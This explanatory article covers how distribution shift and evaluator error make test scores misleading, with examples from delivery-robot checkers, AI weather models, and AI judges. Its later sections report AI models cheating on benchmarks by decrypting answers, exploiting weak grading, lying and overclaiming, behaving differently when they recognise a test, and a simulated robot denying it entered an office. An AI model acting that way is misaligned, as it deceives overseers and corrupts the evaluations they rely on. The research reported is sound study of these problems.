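# Evaluation reliability under distribution shift and in rare situations

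## What are distribution shift and evaluator error?

An evaluation is a judgement of how well a person, model or machine has done a task. It is normally based on a limited number of cases, such as the pictures in a test set, the patients in a clinical study or the trial runs of a robot. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in the evaluation and the mix that occurs in use. Evaluator error is a wrong judgement by the person or system assessing the work. Both can make a good score misleading, and they tend to occur together because conditions that make a task harder often make its result harder to judge too.

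A delivery robot carries parcels to front doors. After each trip, its camera photographs the doorstep, and a trained model, the checker, classifies the picture as "arrived" or "not arrived". The robot is the *system under test*, the system whose performance engineers want to measure. The checker is the *evaluator*. In other settings, the evaluator may be a person or a test set with a scoring rule. The *reference data* are the labelled cases that engineers used to train or validate either the system or the evaluator. In this example, the checker's reference data are 10,000 doorstep pictures from one city, mostly taken in summer, each labelled with whether the parcel was really there.

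### Two things that can fail

If the robot slips on an icy evening and leaves a parcel in the hedge, the system under test has made an error. The checker, which is the evaluator, makes an error when it accepts a picture of an empty, badly lit doorstep because a shadow looks like a box. The checker's verdicts alone don't show which of the two is at fault. If the share of accepted deliveries falls from 90% to 80%, the robot may be failing more often on ice, or it may be doing as well as ever while the checker rejects good deliveries in the dark. Even a steady 90% doesn't show that the robot is doing as well as before, because the checker may be wrongly accepting enough of its failures to hide an increase.

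Telling them apart requires *ground truth*, the correct verdict on a case, to compare with the evaluator's verdict. A *false positive* is a "yes" when the correct verdict is "no", as when the checker accepts a picture of a parcel that was left in the hedge. A *false negative* is a "no" when the correct verdict is "yes", as when the checker rejects a picture of a parcel that did arrive.

Real evaluators make both mistakes. *FailBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models (models that take images and text) as judges of robot tasks, describes a robot that was supposed to pick up grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success". *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits the short programs that read a simulator's state and check whether a simulated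 robot has done its task. In its title, a phantom success is credit for an execution that does not fulfil the instruction, and a silent failure is credit withheld from one that does.

Ground truth usually comes from a source with better information than the evaluator has. For *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), two people independently labelled 90 moments from robot tasks after seeing each complete run, and settled disagreements by replaying it. The evaluator, which had only its prompt and the current camera images, matched their labels 93% of the time. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) instead takes the true outcome from simulator data that the evaluator never receives. A company with robots on ten thousand doorsteps can't use either method, so it must send someone to look or wait for complaints. People who label cases also make mistakes.

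### The assumption behind ordinary testing

Engineers usually test a model by holding back part of the reference data. They might train the checker on 8,000 of the pictures and test it on the other 2,000. If it gets 100 of those wrong, its measured error is 5%, and they expect about the same error in use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together suffice for this step from measured error to expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model must not be trained on it. The test cases must be independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed), and there must be enough of them. They add that weaker versions of each condition sometimes suffice.

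Under the i.i.d. condition, test results indicate how a model will perform in use, provided that the cases in use also come from the same distribution. A model learns whatever regularities help it on its training cases, sensible or not. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that identical distributions guarantee that the correlations present in training will reappear in testing, so the model can rely on them without harm. But a model that learned in summer that a bright rectangle on the mat is nearly always a parcel may make mistakes in January, when the rectangle may be light from a window.

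A larger test set does not help with this. With a 5% error rate, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point either way for 2,000 test pictures and about a tenth of a point for 200,000. That margin covers only random variation in sampling from the reference distribution, so it gives no information about the error rate in January.

### Kinds of shift

Let x stand for a picture and y for the ground truth about it: 1 if the parcel arrived, 0 if it did not. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of picture and outcome, and it factors in two ways:

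p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each sort of picture occurs, and p(y|x) is the chance that the parcel arrived, given the picture. If we factor the distribution the other way, p(y) is the overall share of arrivals, and p(x|y) describes what pictures of arrivals and failures look like. The same notation applies to the robot's own components, where x could be the sensor reading and y the true position of the door. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

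In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose that 5% of the reference pictures are taken after dark, and that in December half of the pictures are. The mix has changed, but a given picture is still equally good evidence of arrival. If the checker is right on 96% of daylight pictures and 70% of dark ones, its accuracy falls from 94.7% on the reference mix to 83% in December, even though the checker itself hasn't changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this kind of reweighting separately as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same but their shares change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists causes of covariate shift that include nightfall, heavy rain, a blurred camera, a worn sensor mounting, and a software module that works in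 Celsius while the rest work in Fahrenheit.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, describes a real start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else, so telling them apart would have been easy but nearly useless for detecting the disease. The company wasted a significant amount of money.

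In *label shift*, p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. For example, ice might cut the robot's success rate from 90% to 60% without changing how arrivals or failures look in pictures. Suppose one kind of ambiguous picture is twice as common among failures as among arrivals. At a 90% success rate, the chance that the parcel arrived is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2), or 82%. At 60%, it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2), or 43%. The best verdict is now to reject the picture, but a checker tuned in summer will still accept it. Any change to the robot, including an improvement, shifts p(y) for its checker in this way. Medicine has the same problem when a disease becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same.

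In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes. Say the delivery company decides that a parcel on an open doorstep no longer counts and that it must be inside the porch. The pictures are the same as last week's, but the correct verdict for many of them is now the opposite. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. Detecting such a change requires new labels, because p(x) has not changed and new pictures alone cannot reveal it.

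Researchers do not use these names consistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found different names used for one idea and one name used for different ideas. They quote a definition of covariate shift under which p(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays fixed. Their own definitions also depend on the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems where x determines y, as a card-holder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift (which they call prior probability shift) for problems where y determines x, as a disease determines its symptoms. A parcel on the mat causes the picture of it, so on their strict reading nightfall would not count as covariate shift for the checker. Most later writers, including Hodge and colleagues, drop the causal condition and define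 the shifts only by which factor stays fixed.

Several factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such mixtures were rarer than the pure types, and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Their rarity looks doubtful for a robot that moves to a new city, where the doorsteps, the success rate and the delivery rules may all be different. But they are hard to handle, because if p(x, y) may change in any way, the reference data supports no conclusion. The textbook gives the example of a world where every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", though the animals look the same as before. Every method for coping with shift therefore starts by assuming that something has stayed the same.

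### Rare and novel situations

A *rare situation* could appear in the reference data but occurs too seldom to be well represented there. A *novel situation* is of a kind that the reference data could not contain, given the collection method. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. An uncommon European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is rare, while a Chinese sign, which the detector was not designed to handle, is novel.

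Sampling more makes it likelier that a test set includes rare cases. Suppose that on one trip in a thousand, a dog carries the parcel off before the camera takes its picture. A set of 500 trips has a 61% chance of containing no such case. In a set of 5,000 trips, that chance falls to 0.7%, and engineers can expect about five cases. Collecting more trips is slow and expensive, but each one helps. Now suppose that the robot will also serve a second city, where some buildings have no doorsteps and take parcels only through wall lockers. The first city has no lockers, so more trips there will never produce a picture of one.

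Evaluating novel cases reliably requires labelled cases from outside the reference distribution, rather than more from within it. Chen and Xia (2026) give the formal reason in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The reference distribution determines p(y|x) only where p(x) is above zero. Elsewhere, p(y|x) can take any value without contradicting a reference case, so its average over the new region is arbitrary, and so is any measure of concept shift that depends on it. A common correction for covariate shift weights each reference case by how much more often its kind occurs in use than in the reference data. A kind with zero probability in the reference data would need an infinite weight.

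*DOLCE* (2025) describes the same limit in a related problem, estimating how a new decision rule would perform using the records of an old one. If the old rule never took some action in some circumstances, the records "contain no information about rewards in unsupported regions". Analysts can drop those cases to get a more stable estimate, but it then describes a population that excludes the cases they were worried about.

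A model can still succeed on a novel case. The checker might handle lockers well, since a parcel in a locker looks something like a parcel on a mat. Chen and Xia use this kind of resemblance to derive a limit on the error in use. They pair cases from the two distributions, keeping the total distance within pairs small, and compare the labels in each pair. The limit requires the model's output and the penalty for error to change gradually between similar cases. Estimating the label differences also requires labelled cases from both distributions, so someone still has to photograph lockers and label the pictures. Software that detects unfamiliar pictures can show when new photographs are needed, but it can't determine the right verdict on them.

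### Measuring an evaluator's errors

Suppose we know that 900 of 1,000 parcels arrived and 100 did not. The checker wrongly rejects 10% of the parcels that arrived and wrongly accepts 30% of those that did not. It also gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, its stated confidence that the parcel arrived.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of cases that are of the kind in question | 900 of 1,000 parcels arrived: 0.90 |
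| False positives | "Yes" verdicts on cases that are "no" | 30 of the 100 failures |
| False negatives | "No" verdicts on cases that are "yes" | 90 of the 900 arrivals |
| Sensitivity | Share of true "yes" cases that the evaluator accepts | 810 of 900: 0.90 |
| Specificity | Share of true "no" cases that the evaluator rejects | 70 of 100: 0.70 |
| Calibration | Match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers | Of 200 pictures with a score of 0.8, 160 should show an arrival; if 120 do, the checker is overconfident |
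| AUROC | Chance that a random success scores above a random failure | Of the 90,000 pairs of one arrival and one failure, the arrival scores higher in 76,500: 0.85 |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold for "yes" changes. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.85 but make the stated confidences wrong.

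The checker's error rates come from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, who use them to show how an imperfect evaluator distorts a score. Their subject is the AI judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models, but the arithmetic is general. With a true success rate θ, the share of cases that the evaluator accepts is on average

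(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

which here is 0.6θ + 0.3. When 90% of parcels arrive, the checker accepts 84%. When ice cuts arrivals to 60%, it accepts 66%. The robot has become 30 points worse and its score has dropped by 18. At a true rate of 75% the two kinds of error happen to cancel; below that the checker flatters the robot, and above it the checker does the robot an injustice.

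That calculation assumes the checker's error rates stay the same. If darkness also lowers the checker's specificity from 0.7 to 0.4, it accepts 78% of deliveries although only 60% arrive, and most of the robot's decline does not appear in the record.

Such changes are common. In medicine, their effect on test performance is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests go wrong mostly on borderline cases, so a test looks better among people who are plainly ill or plainly well. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each in a study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If one patient in ten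 has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the hospital figures, but 50% using the general population figures. For real evidence, they cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about one in three of which showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. A checker validated only on parcels that lay squarely on the mat or were nowhere in sight has the same weakness, and will be less reliable when a parcel is half hidden behind a flowerpot.

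Lee and colleagues offer a correction that works backwards from the accepted share to the true rate. It still works when the success rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new cases as on the human-labelled cases used to measure them. (They call the labelled cases a "calibration" set, which has nothing to do with stated confidence.) They defend this assumption by arguing that the judge and its instructions stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether that is enough. He had the same AI judges grade two different models' answers to exam-style questions, and scored each judge as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that a guesser scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. On mathematics, one judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.40 on one model's answers and 0.52 on the other's, a gap that chance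 could explain. On biology it scored 0.09 and 0.38, a gap that chance could not easily explain, and the lower score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So the assumption may hold in one subject and fail in another, even with the same judge. A delivery company that brings in a new model of robot therefore has reason to send people to check doorsteps again before it trusts the old checker's verdicts.

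## Why can a high test score fail to predict performance in unfamiliar situations?

An overall score is an average, so each kind of case affects it only in proportion to its share of the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, of which 980 are familiar and 20 are rare. A system that gets 99% of the familiar cases right and 50% of the rare ones scores 98.0%. If rare cases make up 20% of the cases in actual use, the same system is right only 89.2% of the time, and its error rate rises from 2% to almost 11%.

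A high test score can hide poor performance on rare cases when the test contains few of them. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 cases are rare, and a system gets 970 of the other 980 right. It would score 97.0% if it got all the rare cases wrong and 99.0% if it got them all right. If 20% of the cases in use were rare, its accuracy there would be 79.2% or 99.2%. Scoring the rare cases separately gives only a rough estimate, because there are just 20 of them. If the system got 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on rare cases would run from 27% to 73%. An engineer who knew the new mix and reweighted the two groups could therefore say only that accuracy in use would be between about 85% and 94%. A kind of failure too rare to appear among the 1,000 cases has no effect on the score.

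The average can also rank systems in the wrong order. A second system that gets 98% of familiar cases and 90% of rare ones right would score 97.8% on the test, slightly below the original system's 98.0%, so a buyer who went by the score would reject it. In use, however, it would be right 96.4% of the time, against 89.2% for the original. The second system is more accurate overall when rare cases exceed 2.4% of the total, but they make up only 2% of this test.

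### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting provides measurements of this effect. It is an unusually clear case because the actual weather is known within days, so when a forecast misses a heatwave, there is little doubt that the error was in the forecast and not the evaluator.

Numerical weather models use physical equations for the atmosphere to calculate future weather. Most AI weather models contain no such equations and instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Once trained, they run at least ten thousand times faster than numerical models. *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says that AI models often match or beat numerical ones under average conditions.

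The ranking of the models changes for record-breaking weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model on heat, cold and wind that broke historical records. (*Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026.) The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, plus operational versions of the first two. The numerical model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for all three kinds of record, at nearly every interval between forecast and event.

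The AI models' forecasts were also consistently too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the errors grew with the margin by which the weather beat the old record. The models' forecasts therefore seem to stay close to the range of weather in their training data.

Comparing models only on days when a record fell is known to favour those that forecast extremes too readily, because their false alarms happen on other days. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models underestimated how often records occur. Selecting record days could not produce that result, so the AI models' disadvantage is probably real.

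Study co-author Sebastian Engelke says in the KIT release that neural networks predict poorly beyond the range of values in their training data, while the laws of physics still apply when the atmosphere enters a new state. This explanation is plausible, but HRES and the AI models differ in many ways besides their training data. A firmer test would change only the training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model can predict "gray swans", weather events that are physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data. They trained the model, FourCastNet, on different versions of the weather record for 1979 to 2015, some of them without strong tropical cyclones, which they identified by low air pressure at sea level. Then they tested the trained models on 20 storms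 from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the top of the usual scale.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| The full record | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| The record minus a random quarter, with all strong cyclones kept | About as good as with the full record |
| The record minus all strong tropical cyclones (Category 3 to 5), also about a quarter | Storms weaken, or stop intensifying far too early |
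| The record minus strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | In that ocean, much better than with no strong cyclones; as good as with the full record for 3 of 13 storms |
| The record minus strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | In that ocean, much better than with no strong cyclones |

For each version of the record, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and ran each from 51 slightly different initial states of the atmosphere, which gave 255 forecasts per storm. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on the full record predicted that Lee would reach Category 5, but about a day later than it did. Every forecast from the models trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover to a moderate Category 3 storm.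 These forecasts were false negatives, and nothing in them indicated that they were wrong.

The random-quarter version had the same amount of data and did well, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the models did badly because they had less data.

The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. A weather service choosing between these models by their usual scores would have had no reason to avoid the ones that couldn't forecast a Category 5 storm.

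Models that had seen no strong tropical cyclones in one ocean could still forecast them there to some extent, having learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly contain information about location, and a model could have tied its knowledge of storms to particular places. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though the training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Whether a case is new to a model therefore depends on how it works, and one can't tell that from where it occurs or from any single measurement, such as pressure.

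Sun and colleagues tested whether the models with strong cyclones in their training data had learned one part of the physics of such storms, the balance between the pressure that pushes air towards a cyclone's centre and the forces that push it outwards. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from both the successful and the unsuccessful models violated that balance to a similar degree. They conclude that the models differed mainly in whether their training data contained storms of comparable strength. Some remedies, such as giving rare events extra weight in training, therefore can't help when the data contains no examples of them. The researchers consider it more promising to add artificial strong storms generated by physics-based models.

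Both studies tested early models. FourCastNet, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all date from 2022 or 2023, although the KIT release, from May 2026, calls the models in its study the "currently leading" ones. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it needed little enough computing power to train 25 times. They speculate that later models will have the same weakness, since most learn in the same way, and that it extends to other kinds of extreme weather.

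Newer models have improved at forecasting hurricanes. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, predicted storm paths very well in the 2025 Atlantic season. This is consistent with the experiments, where even the models trained without strong cyclones predicted paths well, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Strength is harder to forecast, but a model whose training data includes Category 5 storms can do it fairly well for similar storms. Accurate forecasts over a season are little evidence of how well a model would forecast a storm stronger than any on record, unless the season produces one.

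### From written scenarios to simulated robots

In the weather studies, the models received new values but the same kind of input. The change is larger when a system tested in one medium has to work in another. General-purpose AI models that are tested mainly with written questions are now starting to control robots, and their written answers may not predict how they will act with a camera and a gripper.

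*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study done partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five of the company's general-purpose Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were written hypotheticals, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it, although it knew or suspected that it had been inside.

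The study attributes much of the difference to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. A written scenario usually states the important facts, such as that a toddler is present and the object is a knife. A robot's controller must work these out from images and keep track of them while it acts. A model may have learned that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to detect the toddler, a failure the written test can't reveal. This explanation fits the denials about the office less well, because that count includes only cases where the model at least suspected the truth.

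Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates don't reflect those in the real world. The 30 knives handed over in 100 simulations therefore can't be used to estimate how often a household robot would hand a toddler a knife. The sampling error on that figure is about nine percentage points either way, but the choice of scenario matters far more. The comparison between text and robot is stronger evidence than either rate, because the situations were the same in both. But if the researchers favoured situations that were hard for a robot in particular, the gap would be larger than it is for household tasks in general. The study shows that the same model can behave well in text and badly in a robot, and that the text score alone won't reveal this.

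### Close variants of one question

Much smaller changes can also affect performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that answered one variant correctly also answered the others correctly.

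On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When a model had to be right on every attempt and every variant of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so their mistakes come from questions they get right on only some attempts or in some versions, rather than from a small set they can't do at all.

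An average score based on one attempt per question can't distinguish a model that always fails the same questions from one that fails at random. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors always fall on the same 3% of questions, it will answer any other question correctly in all four of four attempts. If its errors are random, it has only an 89% chance of doing so on any given question. The average score is the same in both cases, but a user could learn to avoid the fixed 3%, whereas random errors could occur in any task. A robot that must take twenty correct steps in a row, with a 97% chance of success at each, has a 54% chance of finishing if the errors are independent.

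The differences were much larger among weaker models. Across all 18 models, the gap between the generous and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues picked questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the results don't give error rates for everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. That fits the results from the simulated robots, where the models had to rely on visual input.

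### Tests that a model recognises

A high score can also fail to predict real performance when test cases have features that real cases lack. A model may learn to tell the two apart and behave differently in each, so its score describes only how it behaves in tests. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

The ability to recognise tests has spread quickly among AI models. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site The Decoder. One clue is inconsistent data from a simulated tool. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within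 a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Such statements are useful evidence, but counting them will underestimate evaluation awareness if models can recognise a test without writing that down.

A model that recognizes a test can sometimes answer correctly without using the ability the test is meant to measure. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and then decrypted the answers. Its answers were correct, but they didn't show that it could find the facts by searching.

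Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models in the study did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use.

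This comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets of situations, since real use might simply be easier. But Hsu and Arnesen also experimented on the evaluations themselves. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their success rates, but telling them the evaluation's purpose changed the rates a lot, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. The gap between evaluation and real use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. For instance, an agent that believes it is taking a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in ordinary work. So the score can be too high or too low, depending on what the model thinks is being tested.

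A smaller experiment on another company's models appears to conflict with OpenAI's result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports giving two Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 normally took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but this fell to 7% after peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured "agent behaviour". The rate for the older Fable 5.1 changed little, from 57% to 53%. The added line may explain the apparent conflict, because it mentions behaviour and so hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence, or the models may simply differ. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, which peralice chose because it had shown the most telling change in earlier experiments, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative".

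The same post reports that on a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, the model exploited them. The post provisionally concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and avoids mainly the traps it can recognise as traps. If so, the benchmark overstates the difference between the two models in ordinary work.

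### When familiar and unfamiliar accuracy rise together

Test scores can still be useful outside familiar conditions. There is good evidence that if one model does better than another on familiar cases, it usually does better on unfamiliar ones too.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, following the original methods as closely as they could. Even this slight change lowered accuracy by 3 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and 11 to 14 on the other. But models that had done better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, by wider margins. So years of competition on the old tests had produced real progress, although the scores were too high.

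Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same relation much more widely. They compared many models' accuracy in familiar and shifted conditions, on tasks including classifying satellite images and identifying animals in wildlife-camera photographs. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on suitable scales, the models fell close to a straight line. This held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

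The line is most useful for choosing between models. Predicting the chosen model's accuracy also requires at least some labelled cases from the new conditions, because the line's position differs from one shift to another. A company that picks the best of ten models by test score may well have picked the best one for a new city and still misjudge its accuracy there by 15 points.

Miller and colleagues found that the relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for detecting tumours in tissue samples from different hospitals. They suggest a mathematical explanation, in which a shift changes how the features of the data vary together. Two models can be equally accurate on familiar cases while relying on different features. If the shift affects only the features that one model uses, only that model gets worse. In tissue samples,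 one such feature could be the colour of the stain, which varies between hospitals.

The same thing happened in the weather studies. All the versions of FourCastNet had similar global scores, but their training data differed in the way that mattered for Category 5 storms. HRES and the AI models differed even more, because HRES works from physical equations and the AI models work from past examples. Their ranking on average weather did not predict their ranking on record-breaking weather. The line is therefore most reliable for models built in similar ways from similar data, and for shifts that make every model's task harder in much the same way.

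In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found real cases in which models that did better in familiar conditions did worse in unfamiliar ones. This can happen when a feature that helps in the reference data is misleading elsewhere, so relying on it more raises a model's test score but makes the model perform worse in new conditions. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they chose to compare. Developers can also miss them, because they commonly save many versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores highest on familiar data. They may therefore discard the version that would have worked best in unfamiliar conditions, such as a new hospital.

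## Why do AI judges misgrade work unlike their training examples?

AI judges and reward models grade far more text than people could read. Developers use them to score benchmarks, pick the best of several answers and train other models. But judges and reward models learn to grade from examples, so their accuracy can fall when the work differs from those examples. Each new generation of models brings this risk because the examples can only come from earlier models.

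### How developers train and validate a judge

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, describe the usual training data as prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. Training raises the better response's score relative to the other's. The model's accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the better response scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The scores also imply how confident the model is in its choice. If two responses score 3 and 2, its confidence that the first is better is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%.

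An AI judge receives a question, one or two responses and some grading criteria, then writes a verdict, often with an explanation first. Developers can use a general-purpose model as it is, or fine-tune a smaller one by training it further on examples of grading. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate correct judgements, usually written by a larger model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it receives a correct and an incorrect judgement of the same case and learns to make the correct one more likely. Some developers combine the two.

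Developers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels or an answer key on cases held out of training. Many judges favour a response because of its position, so researchers often show each pair in both orders and count the judge as right only if it is right both times. On this measure, called consistent accuracy, a judge that picks at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first response scores zero.

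### Questions and responses can shift separately

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's input as a draw from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses. A new exam changes the questions, while a new model changes the responses even if the questions stay the same. A validation set can therefore match the current questions but be out of date because its responses came from older models. For a model that scores robots from video, the task corresponds to the question and the recording to the response.

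Models' responses differ in style as well as quality. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models tend to give longer responses. If a judge has learned to associate one style with correct answers, it may misgrade responses written in another.

LeVine and colleagues took a small reward model trained on English summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Most of the drop in accuracy came from translating the summaries. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the summaries translated, and 64.4% with both translated.

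LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed only a few words in the responses, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With heavier changes, its confidence fell too. Confidence therefore gave poor warning of errors on slightly unfamiliar responses, the kind developers are most likely to meet. Replacing the prompts entirely with random words did less harm than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model scored summaries largely without using the source text. This was one small model from 2023, and scrambled words are an artificial kind of shift, but later work on stronger judges also finds that a change in responses matters.

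### Judges trained on older models' answers

Singh and colleagues tested what happens to a judge when the models it grades improve. Nine language models released in 2024 and early 2025 each answered two sets of questions 20 times. The sets were DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 mathematics problems at the level of school olympiads, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. The models fell into two clear groups. On the mathematics, four "weak" models were right 17–26% of the time and five "strong" ones 42–50%. The strong models were mostly newer, so the researchers used the weak group to represent current models and the strong group to represent future ones.

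Each test case paired a correct and an incorrect answer to one question by the same model, so a judge could not succeed just by recognising the better model's style. Test pairs from weak and strong models covered the same questions. The researchers fine-tuned three judges, using SFT, DPO or both, on about 70,000 mathematics pairs from either the weak or the strong models. No judge trained on its own answers. The table shows consistent accuracy on new mathematics questions for the judges trained with both methods.

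| Judge | Trained on weak, grading weak | Trained on weak, grading strong | Trained on strong, grading strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But the three judges did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on those answers even before any fine-tuning. Strong models' answers seem harder to grade in general, perhaps because their mistakes are less obvious, so the drop overstates the harm from outdated training data.

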